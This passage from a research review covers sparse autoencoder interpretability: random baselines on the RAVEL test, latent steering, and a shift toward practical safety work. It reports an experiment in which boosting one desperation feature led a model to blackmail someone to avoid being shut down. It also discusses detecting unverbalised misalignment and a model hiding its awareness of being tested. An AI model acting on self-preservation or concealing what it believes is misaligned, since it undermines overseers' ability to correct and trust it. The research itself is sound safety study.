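| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values | up to 0.78 |
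| Frozen encoder | Encoder vectors stayed random | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions stayed random | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that success on this test cannot distinguish learned latents from random directions. Their main comparison, 0.73 against 0.72, uses the soft-frozen decoder, which keeps each latent's direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This allows a learned component at right angles to the starting direction of up to 0.6 times the vector's length. By comparison, a random vector in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a great deal, so its success doesn't show that random directions are as good as trained ones.

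The frozen decoder is the stricter comparison, and it did worse. The RAVEL score averages success in changing the target with success in preserving everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Above that baseline, the random directions gained roughly a third to a half as much as the trained ones, a larger relative gap than in the raw scores.

That is still a lot for random directions, and the test's design helps explain it. RAVEL trains a mask that selects which latents to transfer, so it can combine many individually meaningless directions into a useful edit. Makelov and colleagues' autoencoders trained on web text had likewise done no better than ones with random decoder directions. A successful edit using a selected group of latents is therefore weak evidence that each latent corresponds to something the model uses.

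Labels have the same weakness. Labels for latents from the soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 at predicting new activations, compared with 0.90 for labels from fully trained autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of current tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

### Single latents with broad effects

Some edits change the kind of answer the model gives as well as its topic. Anthropic tested features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. The model usually treats the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the candidate features made the model choose blackmail when raised.

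The candidate features looked alike when described in the usual way, by the texts that activate them and the tokens they directly promote, but they connected to different later features. The effective feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Researchers can measure these connections without generating text by combining the weights between two features with statistics on how often they are active together.

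Anthropic tested how well this information predicts successful edits, using ten groups of three to five similar features in which only one changed the answer to a prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to work. On a scale where 0 puts the right feature first every time and random guessing averages 0.5, the results were:

| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
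|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections to later features helped more than promoted tokens did, as expected if the edit works through later computation. But the best result is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking, and ten groups is a small sample. Anthropic asks readers to treat these findings as preliminary.

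An edit's broad effects can also be unwanted. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified latents linked to refusal to make a model more resistant to harmful requests, but the edit also reduced the model's general capabilities. The edit remains active when the model answers ordinary questions, so testing it only on harmful requests would miss this loss.

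### How laboratories use latent edits

The published accounts from 2026 describe edits mainly as a way to investigate models. In its work on desperation, Anthropic used them to find out which of several similar features contributes to a dangerous behaviour, so that researchers know which one to monitor. For this purpose, an edit doesn't need to leave the prose intact, as long as the change is specific to the right feature.

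Interest in decomposing models completely has declined. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term effort to break models down into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model does not verbalise. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

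One reason Lindsey gives is that text is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As this ability grows, measurements of internal states become more valuable, whether or not they use sparse autoencoders.

Other tools are now available for the same work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Because the method describes activations directly in sentences, nobody has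 to label a dictionary of latents first.

Steering may not require a trained dictionary. A feed-forward neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, and a latent contributes to a reconstruction in the same form. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and found that these neurons' vectors steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do.
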